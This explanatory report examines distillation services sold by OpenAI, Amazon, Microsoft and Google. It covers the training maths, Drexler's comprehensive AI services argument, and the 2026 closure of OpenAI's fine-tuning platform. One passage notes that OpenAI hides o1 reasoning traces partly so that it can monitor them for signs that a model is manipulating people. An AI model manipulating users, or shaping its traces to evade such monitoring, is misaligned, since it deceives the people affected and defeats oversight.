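# Distillation services sold by frontier model providers

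## What is a distillation service, and what proposal is it measured against?

A distillation service is a hosted product that lets an AI company's customers train a small language model to imitate a large one on a task they choose. For example, a retailer might receive thousands of support tickets a week and use a large model to draft the replies. The replies are good, but the large model is slow and expensive, and the retailer doesn't need most of its abilities, such as proving theorems. So the retailer saves several thousand tickets with the large model's replies, removes the examples with bad replies, and trains a small, cheap model on the rest. If this goes well, the small model answers tickets about as well as the large one, and the retailer switches to it.

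Distillation means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's behaviour. Here the teacher is the large model and the student is the small one. The retailer used supervised fine-tuning, which means collecting pairs of prompts and desired answers, then adjusting an existing model's parameters to make those answers more probable. People usually write the desired answers, but in this case the teacher wrote them.

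Companies could distill models before anyone sold distillation as a product. According to OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024), developers previously had to combine separate tools to generate the data, train the student and measure the result. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI DevDay*, called OpenAI's product "more of a usability enhancement and minor rebranding of their existing fine-tuning features". That seems fair as a description of the technique, but the commercial arrangement is different because the provider now supplies the teacher, student and training in one place, and the customer brings only the task.

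### Copying probabilities and copying text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or piece of a word. For each token, it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, then picks one. A student model can therefore learn to copy either the full list of probabilities or the resulting text.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, copied the probabilities. They worked at Google on image and speech recognition, where the best systems were too cumbersome to serve to large numbers of users. Their point was that a teacher's wrong answers are informative. A picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far likelier than taking the car for a carrot, and a student that sees both numbers learns something about how the teacher sorts the world. For a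 single next word, the loss (the number that training drives down) is

$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_{k} q(k)\,\log p(k)$$

where *k* runs over the vocabulary, *q(k)* is the teacher's probability for word *k*, and *p(k)* is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two lists agree everywhere.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried this on machine translation and then tried copying the text instead. They ran the teacher over the training sentences and kept its highest-scoring translation of each. They then trained the student on those translations as though people had written them. If the source sentence is *x* and the teacher's translation consists of the words ŷ₁ to ŷ_J, the loss is

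$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_{j-1})$$

This is the standard supervised fine-tuning loss, applied to text generated by the teacher model instead of written by a person. It no longer includes the teacher's probabilities.

A vocabulary of three words is enough to show the difference. Suppose the reply to a ticket has reached "We will send you a", and the only possible next words are "refund", "replacement" and "invoice". The teacher picks "refund". Two students have these probabilities:

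| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| replacement | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| invoice | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Loss on the teacher's probabilities | | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Loss on the written word "refund" | | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Student A is the better copy because it ranks "replacement" above "invoice", as the teacher does. Only the loss on probabilities reflects this difference. The loss on text is the same for both students because it depends only on the probability each gives to "refund", which is 0.50 for both.

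The two targets also lead to different corrections, because training shifts the student's score for each word in proportion to the gap between the target probability and the student's. With the teacher's probabilities as the target, Student A's score for "replacement" falls by 0.05 units and its score for "invoice" by 0.15. With the written word as the target, "replacement" falls by 0.30 and "invoice" by 0.20, so this one example lowers the score of the more sensible alternative further.

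The damage averages out over many examples. If the teacher picks its words at random according to its probabilities, "refund" will turn up in 70 per cent of such replies, "replacement" in 25 and "invoice" in 5. Student A's average loss on the written words is then 0.87, exactly its loss on the probabilities. Kim and Rush note that the same identity holds for whole sentences. Text sampled this way is therefore a noisier record of the same teacher, and the student needs more examples to learn from it. Hinton and colleagues point out that probabilities carry more information per example and can let a student train on much less data.

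In practice, training on the teacher's text works surprisingly well. Kim and Rush kept one translation per sentence, which on average held only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's total probability in their German experiments and 2.3 per cent in their Thai ones. A much smaller student still roughly matched the full German system and ran ten times faster. Training on the teacher's text beat training on its word-by-word probabilities for English to German, and the two did about equally well for Thai to English. They reason that an early mistake in translation spoils what follows, so a student gains from imitating complete outputs as well as single choices.

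Hinton and colleagues also introduced a setting called temperature, *T*. When a teacher is nearly certain, the informative ratios are between tiny probabilities that barely affect the loss. Raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to one makes the list flatter. At *T* = 2, the teacher's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. During training, the student's probabilities are flattened in the same way and compared with the teacher's flattened list. After training, the student uses *T* = 1. Where correct answers were available, Hinton and colleagues also included the ordinary loss on those answers, usually at a considerably lower weight. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained without such help made 146. Training the smaller network to match the large network's probabilities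 at a temperature of 20 reduced its errors to 74.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a student on images from which they had removed every 3. The student still recognized 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and 996 after they adjusted one parameter that had made it answer "3" too rarely. They chose the adjustment using the test set, so the higher figure slightly overstates how well the method works. The probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits contained enough information about what a 3 looks like for the student to recognize one. A student trained only on the teacher's chosen labels would never have seen the label "3". Recognizing digits is very different from modeling language, but the result suggests that narrow training prompts don't necessarily produce a narrow student, at least when the student sees the teacher's probabilities.

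An ordinary customer does not see the teacher's probabilities. The customer uses the teacher through an application programming interface (API), which takes in prompts and returns text, and OpenAI's service likewise stores pairs of inputs and outputs for training. Some APIs also return probabilities for a few of the most likely next words, but computing the loss on probabilities requires the whole list at every position, over a vocabulary that teacher and student share. For practical purposes, then, an API customer can distil only from written answers. A provider that runs both models on its own machines does not have this restriction, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* includes "distributions" among the things its student learns from.

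### Generality in the workshop

Companies buy distillation to save money, but the technique also features in an argument about AI safety that predates the sale of large language models through APIs. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) collected papers he had circulated among AI safety researchers since 2016. Much of that community then pictured advanced AI as a single agent, competent at everything, that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Drexler thought this picture confused the process of developing a system with the system that results, a distinction engineers routinely make.

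Drexler argues that people want general intelligence so that it can do new tasks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The ability to do new tasks is the ability to develop new capabilities, which means building systems that have them. The builder need not modify itself or be the system it builds. General ability can therefore lie in development, spread over many services that design, implement, test and criticize other services. Drexler wrote that this general capacity "is not itself a thing or an agent". He called the result comprehensive AI services, an open-ended range of bounded services that includes the service of making new ones.

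The services that AI development produces can then be quite modest. An online translation service, for example, does not need the tools used to develop AI. Its makers can freeze each version, test it before release, and improve the next version centrally with data from every copy in use. Drexler was content for a translator to know history, chemistry and psychology, which might help it translate, as long as it applied that knowledge only to translation.

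Drexler argues that a system would stay bounded because developers who optimize it for one task, and who treat computation as an expense, will remove abilities that don't serve the task. He compares a race car, which can't carry a load of passengers, with a bus, which will never set a speed record. An efficient translation system will not be able to plan a vehicle's route, because that ability would use computation without improving its translations.

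This step is the most open to doubt. It holds where leaving an ability out is cheaper than putting it in, as it was when engineers built translators and image recognizers separately. But the retailer's small model could already do many things before it was trained on any tickets, because its maker had trained it on general text, and the retailer saves nothing by removing its knowledge of chemistry. Pressure to cut costs favours a smaller student, which has less room for everything, but not obviously a specialized one.

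Drexler's report mentions distillation only briefly, as a means "to bound information quantity". He lists it among the ways a developer can constrain a system from outside, along with focused training curricula that produce task specialists. In a passage closer to the present subject, he writes that even if general intelligence does come through opaque and problematic agents, developers could still use those agents' abilities to make compact systems without the dangerous knowledge and goals. Extracting skills from a trained system, he adds, may be easier than learning them afresh. These compact systems keep a general ability to learn, so they are not specialists, but they too are safer products made from a risky source.

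In-house production of specialists is a release policy based on that division. A developer with a general model that it does not fully trust, or that outsiders could misuse, keeps the model on its own machines. It uses the model to write training data and help with testing, and releases only narrow models made with it, such as one that answers support tickets and another that translates contracts. Customers get these services, while few people have access to the general model and the developer can monitor it.

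The 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues describes an earlier case of making specialist models from a generalist, using an internal Google collection of 100 million images with 15,000 labels. Each specialist started with the generalist's parameters and was then trained on a mix of images, half from one group of easily confused labels, such as types of mushroom, and half from everything else. It treated all labels outside its group as a single "dustbin" class. These specialists worked alongside the generalist, whose output determined which of them to consult and which handled whatever they didn't cover, whereas the in-house arrangement removes the generalist from the product.

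The in-house version also goes further than Drexler did. His general capacity is a pool of coordinated services, which the in-house version replaces with a single general model. He also did not propose restricting access to the pool. He held that automated AI development was compatible with strong or weak centralization, and he expected the capacity for it to spread widely. He conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that dangerous agents would be easier to build in a world with such services, and that the services could empower bad actors. Keeping the general model inside one company is partly a response to those concessions. The drawbacks are that the developer gives up selling its most capable product and that a few firms hold abilities nobody else has.

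### Three tests

Whether the commercial services amount to in-house production of specialists depends on three conditions. Drexler does not set these conditions, but this report derives them from the arrangement just described.

1. The developer does not release the general teacher.
2. The models that it does release are narrow.
3. The developer decides which models to build, and oversees the work.

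A developer can release a model by publishing its parameters, or by keeping them secret and selling the model's answers to the public. Secrecy has some value because the seller can monitor an API, refuse requests and cut off customers, none of which is possible once people have downloaded the parameters. But a customer who can put any question to the general model can use its general ability, whatever specialist model he also buys. The test is therefore whether outsiders can use the teacher at all, and keeping its parameters secret counts as a weaker, partial form of withholding.

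Narrowness is similarly ambiguous. The retailer's student is narrow in use because the retailer uses it only for tickets, but it is narrow in ability only if it would do badly at other tasks. The in-house proposal requires narrowness in ability, because a released model can reach people who want to use it for something else. To test for this, one would give the student tasks far from its training and compare its scores with those of the teacher and of the same small model before distillation. If the student scores as well on those tasks as it did before distillation, it has gained a skill without becoming narrow in ability.

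Drexler's text is less strict about control than the test is. He thought that basic research could run with little human guidance, but that developing applications needs a great deal, because somebody has to say what an application is for and whether it works. In his account, those people include clients and users, so a service in which customers choose the tasks would fit his description. It would not fit the in-house proposal, which keeps the teacher in-house so that the developer retains control. A developer would give up that control if it made whatever customers asked for without looking at the training data or testing the result. A commercial service could therefore fail this test and still resemble the world Drexler described.

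### The services

OpenAI launched its service at a developer conference on 1 October 2024. Amazon followed in December with a preview on Bedrock, the platform on which its cloud division, AWS, rents out models from several companies (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now available in preview*, 2024). Two weeks later, a Microsoft employee posting as stevesweetman announced a preview for OpenAI models on Microsoft's own cloud (*Introducing New Fine-tuning Techniques and Capabilities in Azure OpenAI Service*, 2024). The preview's central feature was stored completions, prompts and answers that the platform saves for later training.

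It is harder to date when Google began offering distillation. Google Cloud's *Class DistillationSpec (1.66.0)*, a reference page for programmers, described an interface for distillation by September 2024, with Gemini 1.0 Pro as an example teacher and the much smaller Gemma 2B as a student. That is a month before OpenAI's launch, though an interface in a software library is weaker evidence than a product announcement. By June 2026, Google had documented two more offerings. One is the Gemini service, and the other, described in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, uses teachers and students with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download.

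| Provider | Service | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Distillation interface in the Vertex AI library | documented by September 2024 |
| OpenAI | Model Distillation | 1 October 2024 |
| Amazon | Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation (preview) | 3 December 2024 |
| Microsoft | Stored completions in Azure OpenAI Service (public preview) | 17 December 2024 |
| Google | Gemini Distillation Service (early access) | documented by June 2026 |
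| Google | Distillation for open models | documented by June 2026 |

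## How did OpenAI's service work, and why is it closing?

OpenAI built its distillation service from three products. Stored Completions saved the teacher model's answers, Evals scored models on tests the customer wrote, and the fine-tuning platform trained the student model. OpenAI is now closing Evals and the fine-tuning platform. In January 2027 it will also retire the last of the older models that customers fine-tuned into students, and those students will stop working too.

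### The workflow

OpenAI advised customers to start with an evaluation, or eval, which is a set of example prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. The rule can be as simple as checking for the right word. The customer ran the student model (GPT-4o mini in OpenAI's launch example) through the eval before training it, because without that first score they couldn't tell afterwards whether the training had helped.

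Next, the customer collected answers from the teacher, GPT-4o, by adding the setting `store: true` to each request so that OpenAI would keep a copy of the prompt and the answer. OpenAI said that saving them added no delay, so a company could turn the setting on in a product it already ran and build its training set from real requests. The company could also label the pairs, for example by the department behind each request, to make them easier to find. OpenAI kept the pairs for 30 days, according to its guide to the service, *Model distillation*. That limit would matter little to the retailer with thousands of tickets a week, but a company with 50 requests a week would never have many more than 200 pairs to train on.

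The customer then filtered the saved pairs in OpenAI's dashboard and pressed a button marked "Distill". This opened a form with the selected pairs already entered as training data. There the customer chose a student and could change the training settings. According to OpenAI's guide, a few hundred pairs might be enough, thousands of more varied ones sometimes worked better, and training would take 15 minutes or longer. Afterwards the customer reran the eval to compare the student with GPT-4o. If the student fell short, the customer improved the data and repeated the process.

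OpenAI's *Leveraging model distillation to fine-tune a model* (2024) is a worked example in which models name the grape in a French wine from a critic's review, choosing from 76 varieties and blends. On 500 reviews, GPT-4o was right 81.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini, before fine-tuning, 69.0 per cent. The tutorial saved both models' answers under the same label, so the customer had to filter for GPT-4o's answers before pressing "Distill", or GPT-4o mini would have trained partly on its own mistakes.

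On a fresh sample of 300 reviews, GPT-4o named the grape correctly in 239, the student in 238 and the untrained GPT-4o mini in 194. Chance can move a score on 300 questions by four or five percentage points, so the student and teacher are only approximately tied, but the student's gain of 44 reviews over the untrained model is much too large to be luck. But the task suits the method, because the answers come from a fixed list and the test reviews are from the same collection as the training reviews.

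GPT-4o also got 91 of the 500 training answers wrong, and the tutorial still used them for training. The collection listed the correct grape for every wine, so OpenAI could have removed the wrong answers, or trained directly on the listed grapes without a teacher. A teacher is useful because customers with data such as support tickets usually have no such answer key.

### Prices and manual work

Saving pairs was free. Training and running a student cost the same as for any other fine-tuned OpenAI model, except that until 31 October 2024 customers could train on 2 million tokens a day free with GPT-4o mini and 1 million with GPT-4o. The 500 wine prompts came to about 245,000 tokens, so the allowance covered several passes over them in a day. At the prices of October 2024, sending those prompts to GPT-4o cost 61 cents, before the charge for its answers. (Whether a student then earns back the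 cost of making it depends mostly on how much the customer uses it.)

OpenAI charged for evals at the ordinary price of the tokens they used. Until the end of 2024, customers could run up to seven evals a week for free if they agreed to share them with OpenAI, which would use them to improve and evaluate its future models.

The service moved data from one step to the next, but customers had to make all the judgements themselves. They chose the task, wrote a prompt that got good answers from the teacher, decided what the eval should count as correct, and picked the pairs worth training on.

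Picking out good pairs was difficult. In a reply to OpenAI's forum announcement, *Model Distillation (including Evals and Stored Completions)*, an early user pointed out that the filters worked on labels and that users could not select or delete a single pair. They therefore could not leave out a bad answer that had the same label as the good ones. The retailer would have had this problem with its bad replies.

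In the forum thread *Did the model distillation feature disapper from openai platform?*, a developer also complained that the platform gave too little control over the content of the training examples. The developer wrote that a main reason to fine-tune is to make a model do automatically what it previously did only with long instructions, which requires removing those instructions from the examples. In the wine example, each prompt averaged about 490 tokens, many of them spent on the list of 76 varieties. A student model might have learned the list, so that the customer could stop sending it, but only if the customer had first cut it from the saved prompts. Someone else in the thread wanted to download the logs and use them elsewhere, but could not.

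A developer in another thread, *Distillation*, wrote that the service "just didn't seem productive as a platform", because getting good training data required different methods from saving whatever the teacher produced. These few forum posts describe specific limitations, though they can't show how customers in general felt. Developers who already had their own tools could easily bypass the service.

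### Did the saved pairs include reasoning?

OpenAI also let customers use o1-preview, a reasoning model, as a teacher. A reasoning model writes a long intermediate text, the reasoning trace, before its final answer. For hard problems, the trace may be the most useful part to copy, since it contains the method as well as the result.

Customers did not receive the trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that the company would hide the raw text from users and show a summary, citing "competitive advantage," user experience and monitoring. OpenAI hoped to read the traces for signs that a model was manipulating people, which works only if it doesn't train the model to make its traces presentable. On the day of release, Willison (2024) pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that API responses left out the reasoning tokens but customers were still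 charged for them. The same rule applies to later models, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*.

The saved pairs therefore almost certainly lacked the trace too, because a stored completion was a copy of the API's input and output. The sample record in Microsoft's documentation for its version of the service has fields for the message and the token counts but none for reasoning text. In January 2025 a customer also asked OpenAI to let o1-mini train on o1's hidden traces without revealing them to developers (*Few-shot learning or fine tuning the chains of thoughts of o1 mini*), which makes sense only if the service did not already do this.

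A student of o1-preview therefore trained on hard questions followed immediately by answers. It may still have learned part of the method, since OpenAI said that it trained o1 to repeat useful ideas from the reasoning trace in its answer. OpenAI sold the teacher's answers to anyone who paid but withheld the trace. On the first of the three tests, whether the developer withholds the general teacher, this counts as slightly more than keeping the parameters secret.

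### Microsoft's version

Microsoft built a near copy of the service on its own cloud, Azure. At first it supported one model, GPT-4o, in one region, Sweden Central, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI stored completions & distillation (preview)*. During 2025 Microsoft extended it to five models, including o1-preview, in three regions, according to its *Stored completions*. Customers needed at least ten saved pairs to begin, though Microsoft recommended hundreds to thousands. They could store up to 10 GB.

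The most useful difference was in how Microsoft handled bad answers. When it announced the feature, Microsoft described a company that used GPT-4o to sort news about its brand into positive, negative and neutral. Some articles contained only a link, which GPT-4o could not classify, so the company ran an automatic check that each saved answer contained one of the three words. About 98 per cent passed, and the company used only those for training. Customers could choose among nine kinds of check, including some in which another model graded the answers.

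The check in this example only removed replies that contained no classification, so a wrong classification would have passed. Still, customers could filter by content as well as by label, as OpenAI's early user had asked. Microsoft then scored the models by how closely their answers resembled reference answers. GPT-4o got 81.4 per cent, the student 81.3 and the untrained GPT-4o mini 76.2. Microsoft did not say how many articles it used in the test, so it is hard to know how reliable the near tie is.

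In January 2025, Microsoft added a way to compare evaluations side by side (announced by a Microsoft employee, MahsaRouzbahman (2025), in *Introducing Enhanced Azure OpenAI Distillation and Fine-Tuning Capabilities*). A month later it added commands that let a customer's own software list, read, relabel and delete saved pairs (MahsaRouzbahman (2025), in *Code First Distillation with Stored Completions in Azure OpenAI Service*). Until then, customers could delete saved pairs only by contacting support or deleting the entire Azure resource that held them. Microsoft did not let customers download the training files that the "Distill" button produced, so those files could only train models on Azure.

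### The closure

The one-click version seems to have gradually disappeared before OpenAI announced anything. In spring 2025 several people in the forum thread on the missing feature said they could no longer find the "Distill" button, including one who had saving turned on. By February 2026 the web address of the distillation guide led to OpenAI's general guide to fine-tuning, which now covered distillation only in a short list of steps. OpenAI told customers to capture the teacher's answers "using whatever technique is convenient" and to build the training file themselves, as they had done before the service existed.

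On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began closing the fine-tuning platform, and on 3 June it announced the end of Evals. Most of the dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns. OpenAI added the last date in October.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer train one |
| 2 July 2026 | Organizations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lose access to training |
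| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models stop working |
| 31 October 2026 | Customers can read their existing evals but not change them |
| 30 November 2026 | Evals shuts down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers lose access to training |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini stop working, along with their fine-tuned versions |

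OpenAI has kept to this schedule so far. By 18 November it had removed the October models from its list of upcoming shutdowns, and it described Evals as "Read-only" and fine-tuning as "Restricted access". It directs customers who need evaluation to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist from a small technology site, still listed the January shutdown in early December.

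A student model trained on the last permitted day, 6 January, would run for only eight days. OpenAI had promised that students would keep working until it deprecated the base models from which customers had trained them. In practice this means until the base models shut down, since a model OpenAI calls "deprecated" still runs. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) noted that customers had until 6 January to retrain. A week after it appeared, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down the remaining trainable models on 14 January.

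OpenAI also gave only three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. OpenAI gave no reason on the page for the shorter notice. It says some developers may be able to keep a retired model running by renting dedicated capacity.

OpenAI appears to be keeping stored completions. They were not on its list of features to close in mid-November, and *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's fine-tuning guide of August 2026, still stated that the newer Responses API keeps model responses for 30 days by default. Customers will therefore probably still be able to save a teacher's answers on OpenAI's platform after January, but they will not be able to train an OpenAI student on them. OpenAI's terms restrict what customers may do with the answers elsewhere.

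### No GPT-5 student

OpenAI seems never to have opened a GPT-5 model to self-serve fine-tuning. Early in 2026, a customer asking about the future of fine-tuned GPT-4o models assumed there was "no fine tuning on 5" (*With gpt-4o being deprecated*). In May 2026, a developer listed the models that could then be trained: the GPT-4.1 variants with supervised fine-tuning, and o4-mini with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts (*OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*). OpenAI then confirmed that it would add no models during the wind-down. None of the fine-tuned models on its retirement list were made from GPT-5.

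The May 2026 announcement looks less sudden given which models customers could train. OpenAI released its first GPT-5 models in August 2025, but for the next nine months customers could only prompt the newest models and had to train older ones. A distillation customer could therefore use a GPT-5 model as the teacher, but the student had to come from an older generation. By spring 2026, OpenAI had to either let customers train newer models or let the platform become outdated along with the old ones.

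### The reasons

OpenAI gave its reasons for the closure in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It wrote that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. A forum post in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* reproduces other lines of the email, which confirm the wind-down and its timetable but don't include the reasons.

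OpenAI's argument is plausible for fine-tuning in general. Many companies fine-tuned models to teach them a house style or a fixed output format, and a model that follows instructions well can often do this from a written prompt. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and is too risky compared with careful prompting of a frontier model. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, says that a few companies with their own machine-learning teams train models more than ever, while everybody else improves the prompts and tools around a model. Both men make their living from building around models, and Sawers wrote for Tessl, which sells products for that too, so all three are probably receptive to OpenAI's argument.

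The email is less convincing as a reason to stop selling distillation. The retailer's problem was cost and speed, not misunderstood instructions, so a better large model wouldn't solve it. A small model that does the job without extra training would, and OpenAI may believe it has one. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the first GPT-5 models. If Luna matches GPT-4o without extra training, there is little point in maintaining students of GPT-4o. But customers could still gain by training Luna on the answers of a larger current model, and the email, as Sawers quotes it, doesn't address that.

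Some customers say prompting cannot replace their fine-tuned models. One, in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters and reports that prompting does not produce a consistent personality, even with relevant documents added. A developer in the thread on the wind-down objected that OpenAI's 2026 models had brought large price rises, which seems inconsistent with the "cheaper" claim. These accounts are anecdotal, but OpenAI's email also gave no figures.

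None of the quoted reasons concerns safety or keeping outsiders away from the teacher model. OpenAI still sells access to its general models but is withdrawing the means of making specialists from them, which is the opposite of moving to in-house production of specialists.

Someone in the same thread guessed instead that OpenAI gave up on fine-tuning because it was short of computing hardware, and might offer it again once new data centres opened. Ending new training would free some hardware, and serving thousands of separate customer models is presumably less efficient than serving one model to everyone. But OpenAI has not given this as its motive, and it kept existing student models running for months, which is not what a company would do if it urgently needed the hardware.

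Low use is a somewhat better supported explanation, partly because OpenAI itself gives a version of it. In 2024 OpenAI reported that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models since August 2023. Those totals are large, but they work out to 20 or more models per organization, so many of the models were probably experiments that nobody used for long. In September 2025, OpenAI cited declining usage as a reason when it announced that it would retire several older models, including two that customers could fine-tune. OpenAI has published no figures on the use of distillation itself.

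The burden of maintaining old models best explains the timing. OpenAI has to keep a base model running for as long as it serves any student built on it. In April 2026 OpenAI announced the retirement of a large group of older models, saying it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model. Two weeks later it began to close fine-tuning. Every trainable model belonged to the generations it was phasing out, so keeping the platform would have meant keeping those models. This explanation is an inference from the order of events, though, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI never opened newer models to training instead.

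Microsoft, by contrast, extended support for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a blog post from February 2026, Microsoft told customers who already fine-tuned either model that they could continue to train it until at least "2026-09-31" (presumably the end of September). New customers had until 31 March to join. Microsoft also said that from April it would be the only company to offer training on the two models. This suggests that OpenAI stopped offering training on GPT-4o mini, the original student in its service, before the wind-down began. Students made from GPT-4o mini can run on Azure until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than at OpenAI. For the GPT-4.1 family, Microsoft promised a full year of use after training ends.

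According to the same post, "hundreds of customers" had put "trillions of tokens" through fine-tuned versions of the two models. Taken literally, that is more than 2 billion tokens per customer on average, or about four million of the wine prompts. The post is an advertisement, and it doesn't separate models distilled from a larger model from those trained on human-written examples. Still, the figures suggest a small group of customers with very heavy use, for whom a cheap specialized model makes the most sense. OpenAI could be right that fewer customers need fine-tuning, while those who remain depend on it heavily. Microsoft had reason to keep such customers on its cloud, and it offered the extension only to them and to anyone who joined by the end of March.

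## What does Amazon Bedrock automate?

On Amazon Bedrock, a customer can start with only a file of prompts, whereas OpenAI's customers had to collect a teacher's answers before they could train a student. Bedrock sends the prompts to the teacher, may write more like them, and trains the student on the answers. The customer still has to choose the task and check whether the student does it well.

The service has also shrunk, with less publicity than OpenAI's. In September 2026, Amazon's documentation still listed 15 pairs of teacher and student models. By November, customers could apparently use only two of those pairs for training.

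### The steps of a job

The customer first chooses a teacher and a student from Amazon's list of permitted pairs. AWS's *Build faster, more cost-efficient, highly accurate models with Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation*, the blog post that introduced the preview, advised customers to try several teachers on their own task and adjust the prompts until the answers were good enough. They should choose the student for its speed, which distillation doesn't change. If a small model already does the task well, they should use it as it is.

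Next, the customer supplies training data. According to AWS's *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock*, it can come from a file that the customer uploads or from the customer's invocation logs, which record past requests to models on Bedrock. Bedrock reads the logs from the customer's own storage, so they needn't disappear after 30 days, as OpenAI's saved pairs did. From either source, the customer can use prompts alone or prompts with answers:

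| The customer supplies | Who writes the answers the student trains on | Can Bedrock add data? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded prompts | The teacher, during the job | Yes |
| Uploaded prompts with answers | The teacher, during the job, perhaps guided by the customer's answers | Yes |
| Logged prompts | The teacher, during the job | Yes |
| Logged prompts with answers | The teacher, when it handled the original requests | No |

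Bedrock reuses logged answers only if they came from the chosen teacher. If it uses only the logged prompts, any model may have answered them originally, so a company that has been running a mediocre model can have a better one answer the same prompts.

The customer also sets a maximum length for the teacher's answers and chooses where to save the job's reports. The settings listed in AWS's *Submit a model distillation job in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) don't include the number of passes over the data or the size of each adjustment to the student, so Bedrock presumably sets these automatically.

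Bedrock then gathers the teacher's answers, adds any synthetic data, and splits the result into a training set and a validation set. It fine-tunes the student on the training set only. The validation set is for checking the student on examples it hasn't seen.

When AWS announced the preview, it said that Bedrock also evaluates the student. Customers shouldn't rely too much on this evaluation. *A guide to Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation (preview)*, an Amazon guide copied on the website of HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, describes reports that give the training loss at each step. This loss falls as the student gets better at reproducing the teacher's answers, whether or not those answers are right.

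Bedrock splits off the validation set after expanding the data, so nearly identical prompts could end up in both the training and validation sets. The student would then do better on the validation set than on the customer's new prompts. Customers can supply their own validation data, and they would be wise to do so and to test the finished student on real work.

### A weather agent

An agent is a program in which a model can take actions, usually by calling functions. For example, tomorrow's weather isn't in a model's training data, but the model can write a call to a weather function, which ordinary software then runs. A company may not want to pay for a large model just to write such calls, so it might distill a small one for the job.

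AWS's *Prepare your training datasets for distillation* includes a training record for this agent. Customers put their records in a text file, one to a line. This record has four parts:

| Part | Contents | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | `bedrock-conversation-2024` | Yes |
| General instructions | A request to choose the right function, with a definition of `lookup_weather` | No |
| Prompt | "What's the weather tomorrow?" | Yes |
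| Desired answer | `[lookup_weather(location="san francisco", date="tomorrow")]` | No |

The format is clear, but the answer is a bad example to learn from. Neither the prompt nor the instructions mention San Francisco or any other location, so the agent should have asked for one. The function definition is also wrong, because it requires an input called `city` but defines only `location` and `date`. AWS presumably wrote the record only to illustrate the format, but a student trained on many records like it would learn to give people the San Francisco forecast regardless of where they are.

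AWS's blog post *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation*, which extends the same example, recommends that customers keep the same prompt format after training. Every request to the student must therefore still include the function definition. OpenAI's customers had a similar complaint when they couldn't cut long instructions from their saved pairs.

If the company already runs its agent on a large model, it can train the student from the logs. The company labels each request when sending it, for example with the project name "WeatherAgent", and later tells Bedrock to read only the requests with that label. Each request can have up to 16 labels, so the company can separate questions about location from other questions, or urgent requests from routine ones.

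These filters don't check the content of the answers, and neither did OpenAI's. A sample log in the AWS guide to preparing data inadvertently shows how unsuitable answers can get through. It is labeled for customer service, complaint resolution and high priority, but the prompt asks for a story about two dogs, and the answer stops mid-sentence because it reached the length limit. If a customer selected the customer-service label, Bedrock would train the student on this unrelated, unfinished story.

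The customer could correct the bad answers and upload them in a file, but this would only partly solve the problem, because Bedrock has the teacher generate new answers to the uploaded prompts and uses the customer's answers at most as examples.

### Synthetic data

Bedrock can expand the customer's data using methods that Amazon calls proprietary and describes only in outline. One method writes new prompts that resemble the customer's. For example, it might use a question about tomorrow's weather to write questions about the weekend or other cities. The teacher answers these too, so the student trains on more of the task's variety. Extra examples are especially useful here because the student trains only on the teacher's text.

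Bedrock can also get new answers to old prompts, as it does with logged prompts. If the customer has supplied answers, Bedrock may show some of them to the teacher as "golden examples" of what the customer wants. AWS says a handful can be enough. The student then trains on the teacher's new answers. If a customer uploaded the correct grapes from OpenAI's wine example, those answers could guide the teacher, but it might still get some wines wrong and pass those mistakes to the student.

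Many customers have no correct answers to upload. HKU SPACE's *Optimize video semantic search intent with Amazon Nova Model Distillation*, a copy of another Amazon tutorial, gives this as a main reason to choose distillation over ordinary fine-tuning. Distillation required only a set of prompts for the tutorial's task, which is to work out what people are looking for when they search for videos.

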